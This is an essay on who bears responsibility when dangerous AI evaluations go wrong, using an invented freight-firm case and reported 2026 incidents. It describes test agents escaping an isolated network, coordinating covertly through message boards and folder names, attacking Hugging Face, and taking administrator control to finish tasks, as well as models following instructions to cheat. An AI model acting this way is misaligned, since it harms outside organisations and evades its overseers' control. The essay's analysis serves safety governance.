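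The two accounts disagree most clearly when approval is a formality. Suppose the developer's tests routinely start before the paperwork is signed. On Kutz's view, the vice-president who signs has joined the enterprise and shares responsibility for what it does. On Lepora and Goodin's view, she contributed little, since the test would have gone ahead without her, and so she is less to blame. Kutz seems closer to right here. Otherwise a company could protect its approvers from blame by making their approval meaningless. An approver who knows that her signature changes nothing is also at fault for continuing to sign.

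The two accounts also differ over an approver whom the summary misled. On Lepora and Goodin's account, her lack of knowledge reduces her blame. Kutz's principle gives less guidance, because the approver meant to take part in a test without internet access, but the actual test had it. Lepora and Goodin's graded list is more useful for working out how much to blame a particular person.

### Excuses that people in the chain can offer

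People who create the conditions for a subordinate's mistake can be to blame for it along with him. Blame is not a fixed quantity, so blaming him does not have to reduce their blame. The vice-president might object that the engineer chose to start the test and chose not to stop it. When an adult acts freely and with full knowledge, we often treat that act as the real source of what follows, and this principle is reasonable. It would fit an engineer who opened the connection himself, out of curiosity and against instructions. But the engineer in this case began the runs because others had asked for them, and he did not know about the open route. He hesitated on Saturday because the contract did not specify whether he could halt them.

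She might also say that she relied on experts, and often this is a good excuse. No vice-president can inspect a network, and an approver who overruled her engineers on technical questions would make tests more dangerous. But no expert had given her an opinion on whether the connection was closed. Relying on an expert excuses an approver when the expert was competent, had considered the question and had no strong reason to please her, and when nothing in the answer should have raised a doubt. Thompson observes that people commonly assume advisers bear no responsibility for decisions that others make on their advice, unless the adviser deceived the official or otherwise acted wrongly. The experts need scrutiny too, because if advisers and decision-makers can blame each other, nobody takes responsibility for a bad decision. OpenAI's on-call staff "advised" against stopping the ExploitGym run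 on 27 June, so they and the decision-maker could each blame the other.

The excuse "someone else would have signed" is true more often in organisations than in private life, because officials are easier to replace than friends or parents. Thompson replies that if the excuse works for the first person, it works equally well for every replacement, which would leave nobody responsible. He adopts a modified causal test from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, under which an act is a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce it. The legal philosopher John Gardner describes a part of morality that forbids people to become implicated in a wrong that is going to happen anyway. A better form of the excuse is that the replacement would have been worse, perhaps someone who never read summaries at all. This can justify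 staying in the post, but it is hard to use it to defend a signature that a careless replacement would also have given. The vice-president could have signed on condition that somebody test the connection, rather than signing unconditionally or resigning.

### "The model did it"

The most distinctive excuse is that a machine nobody could predict made the decisive choice. Andreas Matthias set out the philosophical version of this argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that we hold the maker or user of a machine responsible because that person can know and control what it does. But a machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could predict or prevent. Blaming them would then be unfair, and the machine cannot take the blame, which leaves a gap in responsibility.

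Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied similar reasoning to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers may have warned that the system could make its own choices, and the officer who launched it did not pick the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer in the way punishment requires. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, since a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths. By the same reasoning, if nobody could answer for what a tested model does to outsiders, that gap is a reason not to order the test rather than an excuse for ordering it.

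Critics deny that the gap exists, or that it is as wide as Matthias and Sparrow believed. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), argues that the case for a gap wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. A commander who can decide whether to deploy the weapon has some control, even without choosing the target. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that the ways we hold people responsible are flexible enough to deal with such machines. We can demand that people explain themselves or make amends even when full blame would be out of place.

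The excuse is weak in the freight case. The developer's own staff instructed the model to break into a company, and the only surprise was which company it broke into. The specification said "no internet access" because someone had foreseen that kind of surprise. The excuse would be stronger if, after a proper check, the model had escaped through a flaw that no competent person knew about. Even then, it would cover only the first escape, because once people know that agents have found one way out, another escape is a familiar kind of event, whatever its technical details.

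Rejecting the excuse brings back the risk of the "moral crumple zone", a term that Porter and colleagues take from Madeleine Clare Elish. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish found that public accounts of accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447 focused on the errors of the operators or pilots, although automation had shaped what they could see and do. In the freight case, the nearest human is the engineer, who had the least say in how dangerous the test would be.

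### What experiments on delegation found

Economists and psychologists have studied how people behave when they can delegate a decision, and whom others then punish. Their results describe behaviour and attitudes, so they cannot settle who deserves blame, but a reviewer can use them to watch for errors that are easy to make.

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which some participants repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, in many cases close to nothing. Participants tended to hire the agents who shared the least. One explanation is that those who hired agents felt less responsible for the result, while the agents felt that they were only carrying out orders. Similarly, a developer that kept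 choosing the evaluators who asked for the fewest precautions could end up with unsafe tests without anyone having decided to run them.

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured blame by how much people chose to punish others. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, with 20 points to divide. A "dictator" could choose a fair division of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave 9 each to himself and a second player and 1 each to two receivers. He could also delegate the choice to the second player, who gained as much as he did from the unfair division. One receiver could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the other players.

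| How the unfair division came about | Average points taken from the dictator | Average points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The dictator delegated and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| In a separate version, the dictator delegated to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person removed about two-thirds of the dictator's punishment. Delegating to a die helped him less, since in that version a dictator who chose the unfair division himself lost 4.64 points. The dictators seem to have understood the advantage, as 56% delegated when punishment was possible and 17% when it was not. When other students played the game for ten rounds, the receivers did not learn to punish delegating dictators more, and the dictators delegated more often over time.

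Part of this shift in blame is reasonable, because the second player knew everything, chose freely and gained from being unfair. An engineer who starts a test on somebody else's specification has much less knowledge and control. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl 2013) provides better evidence that people misplace blame. In that study, the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes, yet people punished the intermediary more, and the dictator less, than when the dictator picked one directly. This extra punishment of the intermediary is hard to justify by any of the usual conditions for blame, and it fits Elish's warning about the nearest human.

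Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a formula for responsibility, based on how much each player's move raised the chance of the unfair result. Let α be the share of dictators whom receivers expect to choose unfairly, δ the share they expect to delegate, and β the share of second players they expect to be unfair when given the choice. Before anyone moves, the chance of an unfair division is α + δβ. Delegation changes it to β, and the second player's unfair choice makes it 1. If delegation raised the chance, the dictator's share of the responsibility is

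(β − α − δβ) / (1 − α − δβ).

If receivers had expected the choices that players actually made (α about 0.17, δ about 0.56, β 0.40), the dictator's share would have been less than 2%. Receivers actually gave him about a quarter of the two players' total punishment. Overall, the formula predicted punishment better than rival explanations based on unequal outcomes or on intentions, but it would be a poor guide to how much blame people deserve, because it compares what a person did with what people in that position usually do. If every approver signs every request, one more signature hardly raises the chance of harm, so the approvers would escape blame under the formula because they were all careless.

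Blame does not always shift. *Shifting Blame* (2018), a later experiment with a similar name, found that using a spokesperson to deliver bad news increased punishment. Spokespersons tended to express regret, while decision makers tended to explain why the decision was necessary, and recipients apparently saw the regret as an attempt to avoid blame.

Delegating to a machine also lets people obtain misconduct without asking for it, because they can give vague instructions. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments. In the first two, with 597 and 801 participants, people could earn more by reporting higher die rolls than they had seen. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest, compared with about 75% of those who gave a machine explicit rules and about 50% of those who chose example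 data to train it. Among those who set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15% asked for complete accuracy.

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. They found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans to. But about half of the human agents refused to cheat fully, even though complying earned them money, while the language models overwhelmingly followed the instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced the models' cheating but usually did not end it. The models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

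These results do not apply directly to the freight case, because nobody there wanted a real break-in. They do suggest that an instruction to capture a flag by any method deserves more scrutiny when the agent is a model, because a person might object on discovering that the target was a real company. Delegation to machines does not always make people behave worse, however. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that people behaved better when they delegated in a game where a group risks a shared loss if its members contribute too little.

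### Whom experts expect to answer for AI risks

Experts on AI give a fairly clear answer about which organisations should deal with its dangers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Over three rounds, the panel considered 24 risks, including dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks, and rated how responsible each of seven kinds of actor was for addressing them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). Responsibility combined an obligation to lead, the skills and resources to help, and a causal role in the harm.

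Developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks. The people affected by AI received 2 to 3 on most risks, although the panel considered them among the most vulnerable. One participant argued that making them responsible would misplace accountability because they lack the agency and leverage to reduce the danger. The freight firm's weak password made the break-in easier, but few of these experts would probably agree that it reduces the developer's responsibility.

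The ratings concern who should prevent harm, not who deserves blame after it. The survey also treated a developer as a single actor. A panellist who gave developers the top rating explained that developers decide a model's design and critical settings. Within a company, particular people make those decisions, and the survey did not cover how to divide responsibility between the person who chooses the settings and the person who approves them.

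## Deciding who may approve a dangerous evaluation

A company can settle in advance who may approve a dangerous evaluation and who must accept the risk that remains. Leading developers' published policies settle this for model releases, but the versions described here do not name an approver for an individual hazardous test. Armed forces face a similar problem with aircraft and weapons, and an AI company could adapt two of the systems they use to handle it.

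### Who decides what at the developers

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* is fairly clear about who decides which safeguards a model needs before release. The Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, approves or rejects the recommendation and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

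Who may approve a dangerous evaluation is less clear before a model's release. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards once a model under development reaches the "Critical" level of dangerous ability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. But a company often learns a model's level by running a dangerous evaluation, so the riskiest test may take place before the rule applies.

OpenAI (2026) calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and in May it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties. Under the new framework, evaluations provide evidence for deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. The company records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that judgement. It has no equivalent step for the risk of running the evaluation itself. The document covers models that OpenAI has released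 and, "in some cases", models it uses internally. The research model in the Hugging Face intrusion was never meant for release, so it may have fallen outside this process.

The same document makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland, for complying with the European code. It lists five office-holders who may propose changes to it, including the head of preparedness and the chief information security officer, but lists nobody who may approve a test.

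OpenAI has been changing these arrangements since the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks.

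A rule announced in November does apply to individual tests. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent, including evaluations. The rule accompanies a central system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, that tracks research jobs and can stop them. This is an advance on the earlier documents, but Raj does not say who approves a safety case or whether one case can cover many tests. If one case can, the approver may never see the test that goes wrong.

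OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a safety review before a model moves to its next stage, for example from research to internal use. The Safety Advisory Group may review the outcome, and the board committee oversees it. A single stage can include many tests, so this review doesn't determine who approves each one.

After the intrusion, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then reviewed them one by one to decide which could safely resume. It says meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that examined every small test this closely would probably run fewer tests or stop reading the requests carefully.

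Anthropic has come closer to naming a person to approve dangerous evaluations. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and release decisions and received staff reports of policy breaches. The officer's listed duties did not include approving individual tests. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company sends its response plan to internal councils once a model reaches a warning threshold for a dangerous ability. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025), Meta does not release a "high" risk model and stops developing a "critical" one. Neither framework specifies who approves a test that might itself cause harm.

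These policies began as promises about what developers would do once they found a dangerous ability. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies and found that all three intended to explore oversight by boards or outsiders. The companies have since set up such bodies, but mostly to judge models rather than to approve tests. In the invented freight case, the developer could follow such a policy and still let a vice-president approve the weekend's test based on a two-page summary.

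### What the law requires

The most detailed rules on dividing responsibility are in the safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Signing is voluntary, and developers can use the code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined.

Signatories must define who oversees, owns, monitors and checks the management of severe risks. A company can meet this requirement by giving oversight to a board committee and ownership to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research. Those executives assign parts of the job to managers below them. Another executive, who does not run those activities, supports and monitors the work. Auditors then check whether the arrangement is adequate.

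This division addresses a conflict of interest, since the head of research knows the tests best and can change them but also wants the results. In the freight case, the head of research could own the risk while a chief risk officer with no stake in the release date monitored it. The code does not require a named approver for each test, but a company that has already assigned risks to managers by research area could easily specify which tests each manager may approve. OpenAI's public summary of its arrangements names the Irish company's board as the overseer but does not name the executives who own the risk.

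California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries it out. It must also describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, but the company decides who does this work.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further, requiring developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. A senior officer responsible for compliance would not necessarily be the person who approves a particular test.

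Both states' laws target disasters much larger than most test accidents. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The theft of a freight firm's customer records would cause far less harm than that.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company's culture puts growth and fast development ahead of "safety and accountability", and he describes the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

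### Raising the rank of the person who signs

The US Defense Department's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), matches the seniority of the person who accepts a risk to the size of that risk. A programme's staff list the hazards, rate the severity and probability of each, and look up its risk level in a table. They then try to reduce the risk, preferably by designing the hazard out. Warnings and written procedures come last because they depend on people noticing and obeying them. The staff then rate the hazard again, and an official senior enough for the remaining risk must accept it before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard.

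The department's rules let a programme manager accept low and medium risks. A serious risk goes to a programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, and a high risk goes to the top acquisition official of the service concerned. For serious and high risks, a representative of the system's users must also formally agree.

The table below merges the standard's two highest likelihood levels, which lead to the same results. It describes the severity categories by monetary loss, but the standard also covers injuries and environmental damage, and counts any death as catastrophic.

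| Chance of the harm | Catastrophic: $10 million or more | Critical: $1 million to under $10 million | Marginal: $100,000 to under $1 million | Negligible: under $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 100 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| 1 in a million to under 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

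The standard normally measures probability over the life of a piece of equipment, but it also covers "event risk", the risk from a hazard in a particular configuration during a particular event, such as a test. An official can therefore accept a risk for one trial without accepting it for everything that follows. This suits dangerous evaluations because a new model or a changed network can make an earlier approval irrelevant.

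AI developers would have to change the rule about users. The people most exposed to a hacking test are strangers, such as the freight firm's customers, and nobody can ask them to agree. Someone inside the company, perhaps the head of security, would have to represent them, and that person should not report to whoever wants the test.

### Scoring the freight test

Suppose the developer in the freight case had adopted the American table before the test. The manager of its testing programme could then have accepted low and medium risks, the head of research serious ones, and only the chief executive high ones. All the figures here are invented.

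The research lead estimates that a break-in at a real company would cost about $2 million in investigation, repairs and compensation, which makes the severity critical. To estimate the chance of a break-in, let q be the chance that the test network has an open route to the internet, and p the chance that a single run finds such a route and uses it to break into a real company. If an open route would be there for all n runs, and the runs do not affect one another, the chance of at least one break-in is

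q × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).

Nobody has checked the network, so the lead sets q at 5%. The lead guesses that p is 2%, and the programme manager has asked for 200 runs. With that many attempts, the model would almost certainly find an open route if there were one, so the overall chance is about 4.9%. The risk is high, so the chief executive must decide rather than the vice-president.

The lead could reduce the number of runs to ten. The chance of a break-in would fall to about 0.9%, and the head of research could accept the risk. Alternatively, the lead could keep all 200 runs but have someone test every connection and add a separate firewall. If this reduced the chance of an open route to 1 in 2,000, the chance of a break-in would be about 0.05%, a medium risk that the testing manager could accept.

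This gives the lead a reason to improve containment, because someone less senior can approve a safer test. It also gives the lead a reason to choose convenient numbers. The value of p is especially doubtful, since the test is meant to find out how capable the model is. But even if p were only 0.2%, the chance of a break-in during the original test would be about 1.6%, and the risk would still be high. The chance of an open route matters more here, and somebody can investigate it before the test starts.

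The formula probably underestimates the danger if agents can help one another, as OpenAI's agents did. Severity is also hard to estimate, because a model that escapes might reach a hospital instead of a freight firm.

MIL-STD-882E warns against judging software by severity and probability alone, because past records are a poor guide to how often a software function will fail. Staff must also consider how much control the software has. If autonomous software could cause critical harm and staff have not completed the required analysis and testing, they must record the risk as high. A developer could adopt a similar rule for uncertainty about containment, so that a hacking test would need the chief executive's approval unless somebody had checked the network. The person specifying the test would decide what that check includes.

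### Naming someone before the flight

British military aviation relies more on a named person who manages a risk for as long as the activity continues. This system followed the loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan in September 2006. The aircraft caught fire after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave examined the safety case that the Ministry of Defence had commissioned for the Nimrod aircraft before the accident. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared the safety case, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ supported the work without properly checking it, and the ministry's team accepted it. He considered the safety case the best chance to find the design flaws that led to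 the fire.

The Military Aviation Authority, set up in 2010, requires named duty holders for military flying. The delivery duty holder is the person closest to the flying, often a station commander. An operating duty holder sits above the delivery duty holder, and a senior duty holder, usually the head of the service, sits above both. Their duty extends to members of the public the flying might endanger.

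A delivery duty holder must know which risks to life his unit's flying creates. He must reduce each risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth, and judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. If he lacks the money or authority to deal with a risk, he passes it to the duty holder above him. If he thinks the risk is intolerable, he cannot let the flying continue while he waits. Specialists can do the analysis for him, but he remains responsible for the decision.

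This system would have helped with OpenAI's restart of 7 July. Under the American approach, someone had to recognise that the June compromise required a new risk decision. A duty holder for cybersecurity tests would have been responsible for the risk from the start, so staff would have known whom to tell about the message board. That person might still have allowed the restart, but would have found it harder to say that the question had never come up.

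A duty holder needs the power to do the job. If the freight developer had made the programme manager its duty holder without letting her postpone the release or pay for a firewall, it would only have chosen someone to blame. A developer could instead name one senior owner for all its hacking tests and use the American table to decide which risks the owner must refer to someone more senior. The owner could approve a group of similar low-risk tests together, as long as the approval ended when the model, tools or network changed.

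### Approval by committee

Several organisations approved the Nimrod safety case, each relying partly on the others. A committee can fail in the same way. Its security expert assumes that the biologists have considered how severe the harm could be, and the biologists assume that the security expert has checked the network. The chair records that nobody objected, and each member can later truthfully attribute the decision to the committee.

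Committees are still useful. A group knows more than a single executive does, and an executive who wants a quick release may find it harder to pressure five people than one. Removing the committee would make responsibility clearer but could make the decisions worse.

It is better for the committee to advise and one person to decide. OpenAI already does something like this for releases. For a dangerous evaluation, the committee should put its advice in writing, including any disagreement, and the approver should have to explain why if they go against it. If a company wants the committee to be able to block a test, each committee member should record their vote and reasons. The members would then share responsibility for refusing or allowing the test, but one person would still have to accept the remaining risk.

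Assigning responsibility to a team causes a similar problem. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on stopping and restarting, and it also plans to specify which teams must help respond to future incidents. Naming the teams will help staff know whom to call, but a team cannot accept a risk on a Saturday night unless everyone knows which of its members may do so.

### Blameless reviews and named owners

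The strongest reason not to name individuals is that people who fear punishment hide mistakes. If the engineer in the freight case expects to be punished, he may decide the strange traffic was probably harmless. Blameless reviews, such as the one Anthropic held after its own incidents, are meant to remove that fear.

But a blameless review can still name who made each decision. Google's engineers, who helped popularise such reviews in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), also give each repair an owner, who must see that it gets done. In US civil aviation, federal rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight and give that pilot the final say over it. Pilots can also report their mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and a prompt report can spare them a penalty if the violation was unintentional and not a crime.

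Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name, and he also recommended a "just culture", in which staff can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment but still answer for reckless conduct.

An AI developer could likewise name the approver before a test and promise not to punish anyone for reporting a problem promptly. The European code already requires a commitment not to retaliate against workers who take concerns about severe risks to the authorities, and SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. These protections matter most to engineers and junior staff, who are often the first to notice a problem.

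Naming the person responsible for an approval will still make some approvers more cautious about what they write down, particularly where managers might face personal penalties. An approver may telephone instead of e-mailing, or ask her staff to leave awkward details out of the summary. A developer can make this harder by refusing to start a test until the written approval includes the remaining risk and the name of the person accepting it. A reviewer then knows who made the decision and can ask her what she knew at the time and why the test seemed worth running.

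## Specifying, scheduling and approving a test

Most of the danger in the freight case came from choices that the research lead and the programme manager made before the engineer started the first run. An approver who wants to lower the risk has to examine choices like these, because the operator can change few of them on the day. OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face intrusion measured how some choices of this kind affected the agents' behaviour.

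### The model and its safeguards

Choosing a model also means choosing its training history. After the intrusion, OpenAI searched its training records and found that the research model had often probed its surroundings. One agent, for example, had to set the time on a social media post, but the interface didn't allow it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. The training system rewarded it for finishing the task. Such probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

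OpenAI did this analysis only afterwards, so nobody specifying the July tests could have read it. Whoever specified the tests could still have asked whether anyone had checked the model for such behaviour. If nobody had, that was a reason for stronger containment.

The reason for removing classifiers does not apply to every safeguard. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks risky commands before they run. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it sampled from the intrusion. OpenAI gives no figure for false alarms, and many legitimate steps in a hacking test look dangerous, so a reviewer that blocked commands might spoil the measurement. A reviewer that only alerted a person would not change the model's score. The specifier should therefore justify removing each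 safeguard separately, and will find it hard to justify removing one that only alerts someone.

### The network

The test was of agents working separately, but in practice they could communicate through OpenAI's internal package server. Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one login to the server, and the agents used it to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. A repair in early July removed the login from new jobs, but agents then passed messages by writing them into the names of folders on the server.

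OpenAI says it now bars high-risk jobs from reaching the internet, even indirectly through another service, and surrounds them with two independent layers of network controls. Three US agencies published voluntary guidance on such tests in October 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guidance recommends a strict list of permitted network destinations and, where possible, machines that each serve only one job. Such machines would have given the agents fewer lasting places to leave notes for one another.

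The person who specifies a test may have little control over a server that a whole research division shares, but can usually say whether a hacking test should run on it.

### Tasks, effort and instructions

ExploitGym contains 898 tasks. No model had solved 198 of them (22%), despite many attempts in OpenAI's own evaluations. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board, so each was roughly 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task that had been solved. OpenAI considers the difficult tasks a significant factor in leading the models to probe their test environment and eventually find the board.

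Something similar had happened outside hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents it could not open, and it tried to break into the package server to reach the internet.

OpenAI also varied the limit on reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while working through a problem, and set some limits far above those in its public products. Models were more likely to probe their environment and join the message board when OpenAI let them work longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly concluded, from staff use of a model built for long tasks, that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

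The largest measured effect came from the instructions and the software around the model. After the intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI used the setup and instructions of its public products instead of the short, generic instructions it uses when evaluating research models. Unlike the generic instructions, the Codex instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

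Anthropic thinks its models probably would not have gone onto the internet if their prompt had made clear which systems were in scope. That is a judgement rather than an experimental result, but it supports the same conclusion as OpenAI's figure.

### What the figures show about the specifier's fault

The 93% figure does not show that the unsolved tasks caused the misconduct, so these findings should not be treated simply as a list of the specifier's mistakes. Agents may have spent longer on unsolved tasks and so had more time to find the message board, while an agent that had solved its task had little to discuss. Joining the board was also less serious than attacking a company.

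Difficult tasks are useful too, because a test made up only of problems that earlier models had solved could not show that a new model was much better than they were. ExploitGym says that some of its tasks may be impossible, but a task may be solvable even if no model has solved it yet. If the specifier knew of that claim in July, a reasonable response would have been to give agents a permitted way to report a task as impossible, or to allow less effort on the 198 tasks.

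The 100-fold figure comes from preliminary experiments that changed the instructions and the surrounding software together, so it does not isolate the effect of either. OpenAI does not report whether the production setup lowered the models' scores on the hacking tasks themselves. If it did, whoever specified the test had a reason to leave that setup out. The July prompt is unpublished and may already have contained some limits.

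The figures support a narrower criticism. OpenAI had already written instructions for keeping models within bounds in its products, so the specifier did not have to invent this precaution. Failing to consider it would have been careless even if nobody yet knew how large the effect was. Not knowing the size of the effect became a weaker excuse in August 2026, when OpenAI published its results. Someone who now repeats the same choices without stating a reason is more to blame than whoever made them in July.

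Better instructions cannot replace containment. If a model attacks outside systems in one run out of 100 and better instructions reduce this to one in 10,000, a series of 30,000 runs would still include three attacks on average.

### Choosing the date and the number of runs

Deadlines can make a test more dangerous without changing its content. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two employees e-mailed top executives months before the intrusion, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The New York Times saw messages from the exchange, and the unnamed employees say that no extra security measures followed.

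If this account is right, some executives had a specific warning about monitoring and put the schedule first. That is a serious criticism of them, and it reduces the blame on anyone below them who had to meet their deadlines. The account doesn't establish that the warning concerned ExploitGym. A release date also can't explain any haste in testing the research model, which OpenAI never planned to release. Frenkel and colleagues also report that, according to employees, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. This is the closest any public account comes to naming the people involved, but it concerns security in general, not the approval of these tests.

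A rushed test can also produce a poor result. Futurism's *Whistleblowers Say OpenAI Broke Promise to Rigorously Test AI for Danger* relays a 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into one week before its launch. A member of the company's preparedness team said that practice runs had left enough time, but that the team had resolved not to run the tests that way again.

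The scheduler also decides what runs first. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work into its more secure environments first, while many other jobs stayed paused. In a single test, a first batch of ten runs may likewise expose an open route before thousands of agents can use it, as long as somebody reads the logs before the second batch starts.

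Competition creates pressure not to delay a test, though. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause in training and testing as a reason for common industry standards. A programme manager cannot remove that pressure, but whoever sets the release date can, and so shares responsibility for a test that went ahead too early.

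A scheduler who starts a large batch on a Friday should be able to say who will watch it until Monday. In OpenAI's case, the first alert about the package server, the server's failure and the start of the attack on Hugging Face's production systems all fell on Saturdays, and the server failed on a US public holiday. These dates do not prove that a shortage of staff contributed, because OpenAI has not published its rota, and its staff did take the compromised server offline on a Sunday.

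### The evidence an approver should demand

An approver seldom has the knowledge to inspect a test network, and does not need it if she has evidence from people who can, in a form that lets her notice what is missing. Before approving a hacking test, she should have an independent check of containment, a written scope, a plan for stopping the test, and a reason why a safer test would not be enough.

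The person who checks containment should not be the one who built the network or the one who wants the result. Someone has to try to escape, because reading a network diagram is not enough. A diagram of OpenAI's environment would have shown the package server as an internal service. OpenAI says it now continuously has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape their boundaries or contact agents they should not be able to reach. According to The Vanguard USA, the US agencies' guidance calls for both people and AI systems to attack the controls before use, but for operators to use AI systems only where an escape could not harm critical systems. That caution is sensible because asking a powerful model to break out of a network is itself a dangerous evaluation that somebody has to approve.

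The check also has to be recent. OpenAI warns that several apparently unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a security gap. An outside assessor's general endorsement of a company does not replace this check. ITPro reports that the four organisations OpenAI engaged in November will mainly study its models' alignment and its monitoring, and none has the stated task of confirming that a particular test network is closed.

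The written scope should list the systems the model may attack, the effort it may use and the total number of runs. The approver should see the model's actual instructions alongside the scope, because the two can differ. Anthropic falsely stated that the model had no internet access, which made real companies look like part of the exercise. Checking that statement would have exposed the open connection.

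A stop plan names who may halt the runs, which signs require a halt, and who is on duty. In the freight case, the contractor's engineer delayed on Saturday night because he was unsure whether he was allowed to halt a client's test. One sentence giving him permission would have settled this. The approver should also ask whether anybody has tried the plan.

People requesting a test are most likely to neglect the question of whether a safer one would do, because they have usually already decided how to run it. They might be able to use fewer runs, a sealed copy of the software packages, or a lower cap on effort, and they should say what each alternative would fail to measure. The approver should then ask what the company will do differently if the model scores high. If it would release the model with the same safeguards regardless, the test cannot make the release safer, and it is hard to justify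 exposing strangers to its risks.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case arranges such evidence as an argument. In the freight test, the main claim would be that the model will not harm a real company. One supporting claim would be that the test network has no route to the internet, and the evidence would be a dated report from whoever tried to find one. Another would be that staff will notice and stop an escape if such a route does exist, and the evidence would be the results of a practice drill. A reader can then see which claims lack evidence. The research lead wrote "no internet access" in the specification but included no evidence for it.

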